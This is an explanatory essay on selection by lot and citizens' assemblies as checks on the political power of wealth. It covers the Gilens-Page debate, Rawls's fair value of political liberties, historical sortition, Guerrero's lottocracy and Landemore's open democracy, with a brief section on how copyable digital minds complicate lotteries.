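# Selection by lot and citizens' assemblies as protection against the political power of wealth, for humans and digital minds

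## How wealth becomes political influence, and what selection by lot is

Sortition, or selection by lot, means choosing people for a public task by lottery. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and courts in the United Kingdom and the United States still find jurors by lot. In recent decades governments have also brought together randomly chosen groups of ordinary people to study a public question and recommend an answer. Some political theorists would go much further and give such groups the power to make laws or judge the conduct of officials. A large part of their reason is that donors can help a candidate win an election, but campaign spending cannot change who is chosen by lottery.

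This argument for selection by lot works only if wealth turns into political influence where people elect their rulers. That can happen in several ways, starting before anyone votes.

### From money to influence

Running for office takes time as well as money. A candidate may have to give up months of wages, needs acquaintances who can donate, and must be able to recover from a defeat. Lawyers and business owners can manage this more easily than cleaners or bus drivers, so candidates tend to be better off. Donors then narrow the field further. They seldom need to change a politician's mind, since they can back candidates who already agree with them, and candidates without funding tend to get little public attention.

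Politicians in office still need money for their next campaign, and may want a job when they leave politics. A legislator or regulator who hopes to join a bank or a lobbying firm in a few years has a reason not to antagonise it now, even if nobody has made an offer. Lobbyists also supply arguments, draft texts and facts that busy officials would otherwise have to find or write themselves. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg notes that regulators who depend on an industry for information often end up favouring it by default. He adds that elected leaders have the most room to serve powerful interests on issues that few voters follow.

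Bagg calls all this capture, meaning the processes by which wealthy and powerful actors shape public policy to their own advantage. The term covers lawful campaign gifts as well as bribes, and influence over the civil servants who carry out a law as well as the politicians who pass it. It also includes the biases and blind spots that officials share because they come from the same narrow class, even when no money changes hands.

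### Whose preferences US policy follows

The best-known attempt to measure the political influence of wealth is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample whether it favoured a policy change. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income Americans (the 50th percentile) and affluent Americans (the 90th), recorded the positions of organised interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

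Tested separately, support from average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted whether a policy was adopted. The coefficients, which measure how strongly support is associated with adoption, were 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59 respectively. When a single regression included all three, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Several news outlets reported this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion.

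Gilens and Page's claim about independent influence concerned which of the two groups causes the outcome, not how often ordinary Americans get what they want. The middle often gets its way because the better-off happen to want the same thing. Across the questions, preferences at the middle and at the 90th percentile have a correlation of 0.94.

Critics have also focused on how closely the preferences of average and affluent citizens match. When two predictors are highly correlated, a regression has little information with which to separate their effects. Gilens and Page attributed some of the overlap to survey error and corrected for it, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. Omar Bashir (2015) tested whether this correction was enough by running the same kind of regression on artificial data in which he had set the true influence of each group. He set it at about 0.4 for average citizens,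 more than half the figure for the affluent. In more than a fifth of the trials, the estimate for average citizens was essentially zero. He calculated that a true value of 0.41 is roughly 40 per cent as likely as 0.03 to have produced the published result.

Bashir also counted the 185 cases in which the two income groups disagreed and found that the middle got its preferred outcome in 47 per cent of them. This is a good answer to commentators who wrote that the rich almost always win, but a weaker answer to Gilens and Page. In these disputes the middle was more likely to prefer things as they were, and about two thirds of all the proposed changes in the data never happened. Some of the middle's wins therefore came from inaction, and those wins do not show that it can obtain a change it wants.

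In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, argued that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this figure rests on 5.1 per cent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. However, that count gives a large tax cut the same weight as a minor rule.

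The newest challenge is Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Gilens had tried to get around the similarity of income groups' preferences by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this choice can produce the result artificially. The proposals fall into two sets: those the affluent like more and those the poor like more. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor are more likely to be adopted. But the set the affluent like more has a higher adoption rate overall and, by construction, tends to have less support among the poor. When the sets are combined, many proposals with little support among the poor pass and many with strong support fail, so the upward slope flattens, an example of Simpson's paradox. In simulations where Enns gave the poorest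 and richest groups exactly equal influence, Gilens's method returned −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to Gilens's own figures of 0.02 and 0.46.

Enns ran the simulation again with all the influence going to the affluent and applied his own correction, and the poor still appeared to have influence. The two groups' preferences are too alike for anyone to tell from these data whom policy follows, so Enns does not infer that influence is equal. He also doubts the regression in the 2014 article, because its results shift with the assumed amount of survey error.

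People at the 90th percentile of income are also not rich, and this problem may matter most for the argument about lotteries. In 2022 that percentile meant a family income of just over $155,000, which Enns illustrates with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Some political networks of the superrich can require yearly donations larger than that. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their surveys do not represent such people.

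The finding on organised groups has held up better. When Enns treats the public as a whole, public opinion and business groups both predict policy, with coefficients of 3.11 and 2.37 that do not differ statistically. The coefficient for mass-membership groups is lower, at 1.11. Bashir is more cautious about the gap between business and mass-membership groups, because part of the business advantage in the 2014 article reflects how many business groups its data include. Still, the case for sortition is stronger, though not proven, when it rests on organised money having influence that scattered voters lack. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence at all is the weakest part of this literature. These data do not measure the influence of billionaires in particular.

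### Equal votes and the fair value of political liberties

One can object to the influence of wealth without knowing whose wishes policy follows. The American philosopher John Rawls held in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that a just society must secure the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that citizens who are equally able and motivated should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and reaching office, whatever their wealth.

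Two women might care equally about their city's housing law, have equal political skill, and hold the same formal rights, including one vote each. But if one of them owns forty buildings, funds three council candidates and pays a lawyer to draft an amendment, she has a much better chance of influencing the law.

Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who holds it. He accepts that most liberties are worth more to people with more money. Someone who can afford flights gets more out of freedom of movement, but this does not reduce a poor person's freedom of movement. Political influence, however, is competitive. Seats, legislative time and public attention are limited, so one person's well-funded campaign leaves less for others. Rawls therefore demands fair value only for the political liberties.

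By this standard, Enns's 2015 finding would be little comfort even if it were undisputed. People who happen to agree with the powerful get the policies they like, but they may still have little chance of changing a policy when they disagree.

A simple lottery meets the standard in one respect, because everyone in the draw has the same chance of office regardless of income. But the lottery does nothing by itself to increase the influence of those it doesn't select, and it cannot help people who are never entered.

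### How a citizens' assembly works

The modern form of sortition is the minipublic, a group chosen by lot to deliberate, which means to weigh reasons together before deciding. *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (Owen and Smith 2018) traces recent minipublics to Peter Dienel's "planning cells" in Germany and Ned Crosby's citizens' juries in the United States. Most minipublics last two to four days. Citizens' assemblies are larger and longer minipublics, often with 100 to 150 members who meet over several weekends. The one in British Columbia, Canada, had 160 members and met on a dozen weekends over eleven months.

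A public authority usually sponsors the assembly, and an independent organisation runs it. In this report, "facilitators" are the staff who run the assembly, whether they frame the question, choose the experts or chair the table discussions.

The facilitators first send invitations to people or households at random. Many recipients ignore them, and the people who accept, called the pool, rarely mirror the population. The facilitators therefore set quotas, a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. An assembly of 100 might require between 48 and 52 women, for instance, with similar ranges for age, region or education. A second lottery then draws the final members, called the panel, from the pool in a way that satisfies all the quotas. The chance that this lottery picks a particular person in the pool is that person's selection probability. It can differ a good deal from person to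 person, because a volunteer from a group that seldom accepts competes with fewer people for that group's seats.

The panel then spends its first sessions learning. Members read briefing papers and hear from and question experts, interest groups and campaigners. They then discuss the issue, mostly at small tables, where trained facilitators try to keep confident members from dominating. Finally, the members settle their recommendations by consensus or by a vote and send a report to the sponsor, who can usually decide what to do with it. Owen and Smith describe the adoption of such recommendations as "far from systematic", and few minipublics are a permanent part of any political system.

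### What the lot was for

The Greeks had no theory of probability sampling, as Owen and Smith point out, so they did not think of an assembly as a small copy of the public, as we naturally might. They had, however, lived through tyranny and feuds between aristocratic families.

In 507 BCE Cleisthenes regrouped the villages and neighbourhoods of Athens into ten new tribes, which cut across the old networks of kinship and patronage. An annual lottery then chose a Council of Five Hundred, fifty from each tribe, to prepare the business of the citizen Assembly and oversee the administration. The members took turns handling the main work, fifty at a time for a tenth of the year, and a fresh lottery each day picked the chairman. Nobody could serve more than twice. Perhaps a third of all citizens sat on the Council at some point, though only free adult men were citizens.

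The courts took the same precautions further. One lottery chose 6,000 citizens for the year, other lotteries sorted them into juries of 501 to 1,501, and a final one assigned each jury to a courtroom, where it sat for a single day. This left little time to find out which jury to bribe.

According to Bernard Manin's *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), Athens filled about 600 of its roughly 700 magistracies by lot. Manin stresses that the Assembly and the courts monitored magistrates throughout their term, that any citizen could call for a vote of no confidence in them, and that every magistrate had to give an account on leaving office.

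The Italian republics used the lot more for offices than for assemblies. In Florence, on Manin's account, a committee first voted on who was fit to serve, the approved names went into bags, and officials drew from the bags when posts fell vacant. Venice used the lot to help choose the people who nominated candidates. Both cities used it so that no faction could plan on holding the government. They drew from a small, privileged set of men, so giving the poor a voice was not the aim.

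In *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008), Oliver Dowlen finds that selection by lot served the same purpose in Athens, Italy and the English jury. Bagg reports that, on Dowlen's account, drawing lots made it hard for anyone to systematically promote himself or his followers. England and its American colonies introduced lotteries into jury selection to protect trials from interference by the powerful.

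Bagg concludes from this that the main historical purpose of selection by lot was to prevent corruption, and that the hope of a more representative government came later. The history supports this as an account of what people intended, but it is much less clear how far the lottery alone prevented corruption. Athens combined the lottery with short terms, rotation, very large juries and audits. Owen and Smith find no precedent for a body chosen by lot with broad power to set its own agenda. Most Athenian bodies chosen by lot responded to business the Assembly had put before them.

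### Digital minds

All of these lotteries relied on each name belonging to one human being. A digital mind is a possible mind that runs on a computer and may have moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. It could be an AI system or an emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Each running copy is an instance, and all instances descended from the same original form a copy group.

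Whether any existing system is a digital mind in this sense is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman believe that the right computation could produce consciousness on silicon as well as in a brain, and that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. But in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they say only that it is "not obvious" whether current or near-future AI systems are conscious to any degree. John Searle and other philosophers deny that running a program is enough for a mind. The question matters for sortition because a lottery, like an election, depends on how many individuals are counted, and an owner with enough computers might be able to copy a digital mind at will.

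### Three views of the lot

Theorists who accept that wealth distorts elections disagree about how to use selection by lot. Alexander Guerrero, who coined the name lottocracy for his system, and Hélène Landemore, who calls her model open democracy, would have citizens chosen by lot make the laws. Bagg thinks a legislature chosen by lot would depend too heavily on its facilitators. He proposes citizen oversight juries, each of which would judge whether private interests had captured one official decision. Others would keep elections at the centre of democracy and reduce the influence of money directly, through public campaign funding and spending limits.

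Much of the disagreement is about facts. If well-off people accept invitations more often than poor people do, wealth has shaped the pool before the draw. After the draw, lobbies can still try to influence the members through the experts who address them and the staff who frame their question. Nobody has yet shown how a lottery could admit digital minds without favoring whoever makes the most copies. It is also uncertain how much any random panel would change where one person or firm has thousands of times the resources of another.

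## The case for giving lawmaking to citizens drawn by lot

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, wants to abolish elections, while most people who worry about money in politics want to reform them. He gave his reasons in a 2014 paper, "Against Elections", and spent the following decade working out a system of government without elections for his book *Lottocracy* (2024). Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would also have ordinary citizens make the laws, but she starts from an objection about equality that would apply even in a country where nobody had ever used money to influence a politician.

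### From voter ignorance to capture

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) explains why citizens elect representatives. They cannot all study water quality and trade policy, so they hand the job to someone whose fear of losing the next election should keep her working for them. Guerrero argues that this works only if there is "meaningful accountability", by which he means that voters know enough to follow what she does and to judge whether she does it well. Without that knowledge, voters cannot tell whether she deserves to lose her seat, so their power to vote her out is of little use.

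Suppose a representative votes in a subcommittee to delay a limit on a chemical in drinking water. A voter may never hear about the vote, which Guerrero calls conduct ignorance, or may know nothing about the chemical, which he calls issue ignorance. A voter who knows about both may still be unable to say whether the delay is good for the country (broad evaluative ignorance) or even for their own children (narrow evaluative ignorance). Guerrero thinks any of these four kinds of ignorance can stop a voter from holding the representative to account.

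This can happen even when voters are intelligent. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who gave up her evenings to study chemical regulation would gain next to nothing from it. Political scientists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. Guerrero adds that modern policy is so technical that even this much study might not be enough.

Elected officials may still follow public opinion closely, so that uninformed opinion steers policy, which Guerrero calls "garbage in, garbage out". Or they may ignore it, leaving only people with a large stake in their decisions to check them. Guerrero thinks the second outcome is more likely and leads to capture.

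A captured official may sincerely believe in the policy an industry wants because, like the regulators Bagg describes, she depends on that industry for her information. Guerrero expects powerful interests to capture legislative hearings and expert agencies too, so that they lend respectability to decisions those interests have already shaped.

Guerrero, like Bagg, expects the problem to be worst on issues few voters follow. In a 2014 essay, excerpted in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero*, he names defence spending, insurance, pharmaceuticals, farming, energy and finance as areas where the industries get what they want. A legislature that covers every subject makes this easier, because an argument over health care or immigration can absorb the public's attention for a year or two while other bills move through committee. Members also have a lot of say over which committees they join, so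 farm states have more than their share of seats on the agriculture committee.

Some steps in this argument have better evidence than others. Political scientists have documented voter ignorance for decades. To argue that ignorance leads to capture, Guerrero relies partly on Gilens, whom he cites as having demonstrated that US policy mostly follows the highest earners when their preferences conflict with everyone else's. Since Enns's criticisms, that finding supports the argument much less than it seemed to in 2014. The association between business groups and policy has held up better. It also fits Guerrero's argument more closely, because he is concerned with industries that know exactly which obscure rule they want changed.

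Yoram Gat raised a different objection to the essay on Equality by Lot, a blog about sortition. He argued that if ignorance were the main problem, politicians would be able to fool the public and would have high approval ratings, but voters dislike politicians and re-elect them anyway. Gat thinks the main problem is that only people who are already well known can win a large election, and they belong to an elite with its own interests, so even a perfectly informed voter would have nobody good to choose. Guerrero agrees that the choice is narrow, because he believes powerful interests decide who can become a viable candidate. But Gat is right that better information alone would not widen it.

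### Why Guerrero does not want to repair elections

Capture is one of four faults that Guerrero finds in elections. In a podcast interview with UVA Law (2023), he also blamed them for rewarding short-term policies, for sorting citizens into two hostile camps (at least under the US system), and for putting an unrepresentative group of mostly white, male and wealthy people in charge. He became interested in lotteries at law school, where he talked to scholars of election and campaign finance reform and came to think that their reforms could not fix the fundamental problems.

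In his 2021 paper, Guerrero considers alternatives to lawmaking by lot. Civic education and better media might help a little, but ordinary people would still lack the time to follow everything a legislature does. Voters could rely on party labels or endorsements, but finding out which endorsements to trust can take as much work as studying the issue. They could reward governments when life improves and punish them when it gets worse, but Guerrero cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that voters sometimes punish incumbents for events the incumbents did not cause. Moving power to small towns would make government easier to follow, but a town cannot manage a pandemic or climate change. Giving extra votes to educated people would violate political equality, and Guerrero suspects that an educated electorate would also be open to capture.

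These dismissals are brief, and Guerrero says they are not decisive. His own paper describes a way to reduce voter ignorance without abolishing elections. Congress could split into thirty specialised legislatures, and each citizen could vote for the members of only three, perhaps for five to ten years at a time. A voter who had to follow only education, transport and immigration might follow them reasonably well.

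Guerrero still prefers the lottery because candidates for these specialised legislatures would have to campaign, and lobbies could aim advertising at the known group of people who elected them. So the lottery's distinctive contribution is to remove campaigns and candidates. Much of the reduction in ignorance comes from legislators and voters concentrating on one subject, which does not require a lottery.

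### What the lottery changes

Suppose a national legislature fills its 300 seats by lottery from all adults, and everyone picked agrees to serve. The richest 1 per cent would get 3 seats on average, with about a 5 per cent chance of getting none and about one chance in a thousand of getting ten or more. A billionaire could spend $100 million on advertising the week before the draw without changing these figures, because there would be no voters to persuade.

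The median member of the US Congress has more than twelve times the wealth of the median American household, according to a Boston Review review of Guerrero's *Lottocracy*. Under a lottery, the richest hundredth of the population would on average get the same share of seats as any other hundredth. Alexander Scott's *Ensuring Fair Value* uses Guerrero's model to defend sortition on Rawls's principles. It argues that sortition avoids the undue influence that elections give to people with characteristics Rawls considers morally arbitrary.

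The calculation assumes that rich and poor people accept their invitations at the same rate. It also counts only seats, and a wealthy person may be more interested in influencing the other 297 members than in holding a seat.

Guerrero thinks a legislature chosen by lot would also be harder to buy. Members would have no campaign to pay for, so they would have no honest reason to take money from anyone with an interest in their decisions. They would leave after a few years, so anyone trying to buy them would have to start again with every new group. By contrast, a lobby can cultivate an elected committee chair for decades, and she becomes more useful to it as she gains seniority.

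Guerrero explains capture by saying that voters can't hold representatives to account, but voters could not remove lot-drawn legislators at all. If a lack of accountability were enough to produce capture, lottocracy would be worse than the system it replaced. He therefore needs to claim that capture also requires leverage over officials, which elections provide by making them depend on donors. This is convincing about campaign money but less so about ideas, since people picked by lot already have whatever opinions the media have given them. The *Boston Review* critic asks why a period of study would free them from those opinions, and Bagg thinks private interests would capture the facilitators instead.

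Guerrero replaces accountability with what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls indicative representation. An elected representative is meant to track what her constituents think, whereas a member drawn by lot has no constituents. But she resembles some of the people outside the chamber, so her conclusions are evidence of what they would conclude. If 200 of the 300 members came to support the limit on the chemical after weeks of hearings, someone who had never thought about it could reasonably believe that most people would support it if they studied it too. This inference depends on the members being a fair sample and the hearings being fair. Otherwise, the vote is weak evidence of what the public would think after studying the issue.

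### Guerrero's single-issue legislatures

Guerrero would replace Congress with a set of legislatures that each handle one area, such as agriculture, energy or immigration. The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014) quotes the 2014 version, in which each legislature had 300 members serving three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. All adult citizens were eligible. He has since kept the basic plan but changed the numbers.

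| | Guerrero's 2021 paper | The 2024 book, according to Boston Review |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | 30 | 20 |
| Members in each | 300 | 450 |
| Seats in total | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Term | 3 years | 3 years |
| New members a year in each | 100 | 150 |
| Pay | Perhaps $500,000 a year, or a large multiple of usual income | Perhaps $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times usual income for people who earn more than that |

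The total number of seats is the same, but the pay is very different. A nurse who earns $70,000 would have received about seven times her salary under the earlier plan but would receive less than one and a half times her salary under the later one. Under the later plan, a lawyer who usually makes $400,000 would receive $440,000, more than four times as much as the nurse for the same work. Neither plan forces anyone to serve. Guerrero thinks a state can compel attendance but not good faith, so he would cover relocation costs and protect members' jobs instead.

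Members would first choose what to work on. In the book's version, advocacy and citizens' groups put forward proposals, and the 300 members in their second or third year select from them. A poll of citizens who have followed five days of discussion helps guide the choice. The legislature then begins a learning phase, much as a citizens' assembly does.

Guerrero proposes rules for who gets to speak. Experts would need qualifications such as advanced degrees, peer-reviewed research, long professional experience or experience of living with a problem. They would have to disclose their funders and employers. Officials could put the qualified people in a database and draw speakers from it at random. Campaigners might get fifteen minutes to speak if they collected enough signatures. A separate assembly of veteran members would oversee the selection.

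After the learning phase, members consult the public, discuss the proposals in small groups and in full session, and write a bill with help from professional drafters. Guerrero wants some members to argue against whatever view is winning, since groups can come to agree for bad reasons. The legislature publishes its draft for comment and then votes. In most cases the majority decides, and the result becomes law either directly or with the agreement of the executive or another legislature.

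Consultation has been one of the more disputed parts of the plan, even among people who like the rest. In the comments on Equality by Lot's *Alex Guerrero* (2014), Terry Bouricius, a former member of the Vermont legislature, warned that members who went home to hold town meetings would face crowds, slogans and threats, and that powerful interests could dominate the meetings. He compared this to trial jurors attending public hearings as well as the trial, and suggested anonymous written submissions instead. Guerrero replied that he was torn. He thought secret votes and good rules could limit intimidation, and he wanted to keep some form of consultation because people outside the chamber would need to hear the reasons for a law before they accepted it. Both have a point, but Bouricius's worry is more relevant to the political power of wealth, since a rich organisation can fill a hall more easily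 than a poor one.

Splitting lawmaking into twenty subjects also creates disputes over which legislature should handle an issue. Energy and environmental policy, for example, constantly overlap. Guerrero proposes further lot-drawn bodies, called structural assemblies, to coordinate the legislatures and settle these disputes. Two legislatures could also work on a bill together, or merge if they kept clashing.

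He does not want an elected president either, because he thinks presidential elections set the whole political agenda and turn it into a contest of personalities. Executive assemblies of lot-drawn citizens and appointed officials would take over the president's work. Government agencies would continue much as now, except that the relevant legislature would choose their heads and check their results. He devotes only about ten pages of the book to the executive. He told the UVA Law podcast that long-serving officials might learn to manipulate figures in ways that ordinary members could not detect.

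### Safeguards against bribes and rewards

Even without campaign donations, a company could pay a legislator in cash or offer her a job afterwards. Guerrero would bar members from contact with interested parties outside the official process, and from receiving money or other benefits from them before, during or after their service. Members would agree to monitoring, and in the 2021 version their large salary depends on following these rules. He points out that courts already manage to isolate juries in high-profile trials.

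The comparison with juries is encouraging but limited. A jury hears one case, usually for days or weeks, and nobody expects jurors to meet the public. Members under Guerrero's proposal would serve for three years, and their job would include listening to industries that would gain or lose from a law. Somebody would have to separate proper consultation from improper contact in thousands of meetings. Enforcing the rule about later rewards would also take a growing staff, since about 3,000 members would leave the federal legislatures each year, or about 30,000 over a decade. And if the deterrent to dishonesty is losing the salary, cutting it from $500,000 to $100,000 would weaken that deterrent.

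The safeguards for experts seem stronger. If a lottery picks speakers from everyone qualified in a field, a company gains little by paying one scientist, and Guerrero says it would have to buy off the whole discipline. This protects well when the discipline is large and has many sources of funding, but it would protect poorly in a narrow technical subject where most specialists have worked for the same few firms.

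The *Boston Review* critic finds the weakest point earlier, in the choice of agenda. Few people would know that a legislature on water quality existed, or have the time and money to prepare a proposal for it, and the businesses it regulates would be among those few. They could submit a flood of minor proposals to crowd out a strict one. They could also pay supporters to attend the five days of discussion and answer the poll. Guerrero replies to such worries that specialised legislatures would at least bring lobbying into the open, and that lobbies already know which congressional committee to visit. He is probably right that his system would be easier to monitor, provided that people paid attention to it. The critic also argues that the same rules against bribes and later rewards could apply to elected politicians.

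Members would also need to be capable of the work. The critic accepts that anyone can learn to judge policy with enough time and training, but doubts that three years is enough for people who may start with weak reading skills. The critic also notes that members would leave just as they became useful. Guerrero replies that they would have to master only one subject, while an elected legislator has to vote on everything and spends much of her time raising funds.

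### Life without a vote

At any moment, about 99.997 per cent of citizens would neither sit in a federal legislature chosen by lot nor vote for its members. Guerrero argues that they would lose less than they think, because one person's vote has almost no chance of changing an election. According to Amanda Greene's (2026) review of *Lottocracy*, he puts the lifetime chance of serving in some lottocratic institution at about 12 per cent.

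The national legislatures alone could not come close to producing the 12 per cent figure. They would admit 3,000 people a year, or 180,000 over sixty years of adult life, which is fewer than one in a thousand American adults. Most of the 12 per cent must come from the state and local bodies that Guerrero also wants to fill by lot. For most people, a turn in government would mean a term on something like a county transport board, and the chance of making national law would remain tiny.

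Greene's main criticism is that lottocracy has no obvious place for a permanent opposition. Opposition parties have a reason to find fault with whatever the majority proposes, and she follows John Stuart Mill in thinking that a legislature needs a permanent base for such resistance, even though some of it will be unproductive. She also worries that a mass movement for reform could not take power in a country with no leaders to replace, and that its frustration might threaten political stability. Guerrero expects people to go on protesting, organising and donating to causes. But under lottocracy a movement could not gain control of the government by winning an election, and would depend on the next 150 members of the relevant legislature agreeing with it.

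Whether lawmaking by lot counts as democracy depends on the definition. In the discussion under Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero's new book* (2024), Guerrero proposed four measures: equal respect for all community members, real opportunities to take part, protection of individual rights, and policies that would change if people's beliefs and values changed. A system has to do well on all four, and it can be more or less democratic. Elections aren't on the list, so lottocracy can qualify. A critic could reply that people who are never drawn don't get a real opportunity to take part.

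### Landemore's case: elections favour people who stand out

Guerrero's argument would be much weaker in a country that paid for all campaigns from taxes, controlled lobbying strictly and kept its voters well informed. Landemore's would be almost as strong there, because she objects in *Open Democracy* (2020) that even clean elections give citizens unequal access to power by favouring people who stand out.

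She builds on Manin's analysis of elections. Voters may prefer a candidate for any reason, including looks or family name, so the rules cannot guarantee candidates equal treatment. To choose one candidate over the others, voters have to see a quality they value and that the others seem to lack. They must also notice the candidate, which helps people who are already prominent. And candidates have to spend money to become known. Only this last requirement directly favors the wealthy, and public funding could reduce that advantage. The other advantages would remain however fair the campaign, because they come from the act of choosing.

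Elections therefore treat people equally as voters but not as candidates. The law may let anyone stand, but a shy bus driver with an ordinary manner has almost no prospect of office. Landemore thinks the founders of modern representative government wanted this inequality. They designed a system in which the people would choose their rulers without ruling, and they expected voters to choose their social superiors. Aristotle had already associated elections with oligarchy and the lot with democracy.

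Landemore's remedy is to give citizens equal access to the position of representative. She argues that they should take turns governing. A lottery gives each citizen the same chance in every draw, and rotation spreads the chances over time. This also protects selection from the influence of money, though that is not its purpose, because nobody can improve their odds through wealth, charm, beauty or a famous surname. *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), her book for a general audience, compares democracy to a good party at which even the shyest guests feel able to speak.

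One can accept Manin's account of elections without finding them unjust. We usually want people to choose a surgeon for her ability, and it is no objection that some applicants have no chance. Landemore's argument depends on politics being different, in that no group of citizens can claim to be generally better at deciding what the community should do. It also depends on the number of assemblies. A single national assembly of 500 people, replaced every year, would seat about 30,000 citizens in sixty years, and a tiny equal chance of serving may not feel much better than a tiny equal influence over elections. Most people would get a turn only if there were very many assemblies.

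Landemore also believes that ordinary citizens would govern well. In an earlier book, *Democratic Reason* (2012), she argued that a group whose members see a problem in different ways will often solve it better than a group of very able people who think alike, and that a lottery preserves those differences. Guerrero likewise assumes that knowledge is scattered across society. In the 2024 discussion, Gat asked him what use diversity would be to an elite that governs quite successfully in its own interest. Guerrero answered that elites do make mistakes by their own standards, but that his main objection is to their aims. The distinction is sensible because a varied group may notice that a policy is failing, but only a group with different interests will object to a policy that achieves the wrong aims.

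### Representation and legitimacy without elections

Landemore separates representation, democracy and legitimacy, which people often confuse when they treat "representative" as meaning "elected" and infer that someone nobody voted for has no right to speak for others. A person represents others when she acts or stands for them in a way they recognise. How democratic that representation is depends on who had access to the role and on what terms. Whether she has the right to make binding decisions is a matter of legitimacy, which needs its own justification.

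This lets Landemore recognise several kinds of democratic representative. Members drawn by lot are the clearest case, because everyone has an equal chance of being drawn and rotation includes more people over time. People who turn up to a town meeting, for example, represent those who stay at home, and anybody may join them. She also discusses liquid representation, in which citizens can give their vote to anyone else they trust and take it back, so people can gain influence without standing in a conventional election. She accepts that those who turn up tend to be an unusual group. But she counts openness as a democratic quality in itself, and a system made only of lotteries would make a citizen with a pressing grievance wait to be drawn.

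She does not think individual consent can explain legitimacy, since nobody asks each citizen to consent to the government, and many voters get a representative they voted against. She thinks it matters more that a majority has authorised the method of choosing lawmakers. A country might hold a referendum on a constitution that gives lawmaking power to an assembly drawn by lot. Its members would then have authority even though nobody had voted for them, much as a juror has authority to convict. A majority could also vote later to abolish the lottery.

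The comparison with jurors is limited, because jurors apply existing laws to one defendant under a judge's direction, whereas an assembly would decide what the laws are. People who lose under an electoral system can at least campaign to remove the winners, an option they would not have against members chosen by lot. Landemore replies in part that assembly members would have to explain their decisions in public and would soon return to ordinary life under the laws they had passed. She also proposes other ways for citizens to intervene, which Guerrero's critics say his plan lacks.

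### What surrounds Landemore's assembly

The central institution of Landemore's open democracy is the open mini-public, an assembly of about 150 to 1,000 members that may sit for a few days to a few years. Unlike Guerrero's specialised legislatures, it is meant to handle general business, and it stays connected to the wider public through online platforms and other local or temporary assemblies.

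She bases the system on five principles: rights of participation, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency. The participation rights would do much to keep the assembly from becoming a closed group. Citizens who collected enough signatures could put a proposal on the agenda or force a referendum on a law the assembly had passed. Transparency would let citizens see what the members were doing and send in information or criticism in time for the members to use it.

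Her main example is Iceland, which tried to write a new constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. A forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, met for a day to discuss the values the constitution should express. Voters then elected 25 drafters from more than 500 candidates, with national politicians barred from standing. The Supreme Court annulled that election on technical grounds, and parliament appointed nearly all the winners to a council instead. The council put successive drafts online and received thousands of comments, some of which changed the text. About two thirds of those who voted in a 2012 referendum supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it.

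Iceland shows that a small country can open the writing of a constitution to the public and produce a serious document. It is a much weaker test of rule by lot, because the drafters had won an election, though an unusual one. It also gives Landemore's supporters a reason to think that advice from citizens will not be enough while elected politicians have the final say.

### How much of the electoral system should go

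Guerrero argues in the book for abolishing elections entirely, because keeping them anywhere in the system would bring back many of the faults he describes. He objects to a popular compromise in which one chamber of parliament is elected and the other drawn by lot. The elected chamber would still need candidates, donors and parties. He has similar doubts about one-off citizens' assemblies that advise elected governments, because the governments can ignore them, as the French government did with some of its climate convention's proposals.

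Yet he does not propose to replace Congress right away. In the UVA Law interview he called that "an absurd place to start" and recommended first trying lot-drawn bodies in towns, counties and perhaps states, and watching closely for problems. This is prudent, but hard to reconcile with his objection to mixed systems. Every experiment would take place in a country that still had elections, so people could always blame its failures on those elections, and its successes might depend on protections that only elected governments were providing. A trial in a town also could not show how twenty national legislatures would behave with nobody above them.

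*Open Democracy* is less absolute. Landemore no longer makes elections central, but she defines democratic representation by equality of access and allows other methods that move towards it, including liquid voting. Referendums remain important, so the whole electorate still votes, though on laws more often than on people. By 2026 she had moved closer to Guerrero on who should govern. In *Politics Without Politicians*, she asks whether democracies need professional politicians at all and proposes that citizens drawn by lot do the job as temporary stewards.

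The two still disagree about participation by volunteers. Guerrero groups *Open Democracy* with books that usefully start the conversation but give too little detail and can seem too optimistic about the risks of sortition. His sharper objection is that self-selection skews participation on every demographic dimension that matters, a point the *Boston Review* critic quotes. People who answer an online consultation or turn up to a meeting tend to have more education, time and confidence than those who don't.

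Of the differences between the two plans, this one matters most for the political power of wealth. Landemore's participation rights address the complaint that a lottery leaves most citizens with nothing to do, and they would let the public overturn a captured assembly. But petitions can be expensive. In US states that allow citizens to put laws on the ballot, sponsors routinely pay companies to collect signatures and then pay for advertising. In an open system, everyone would have the same formal right to launch a petition, but rich campaigners would have more money to spend on one. Guerrero's plan is more restrictive, though it would also let groups earn speaking time by collecting signatures.

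## The case for using the lot only to check officials

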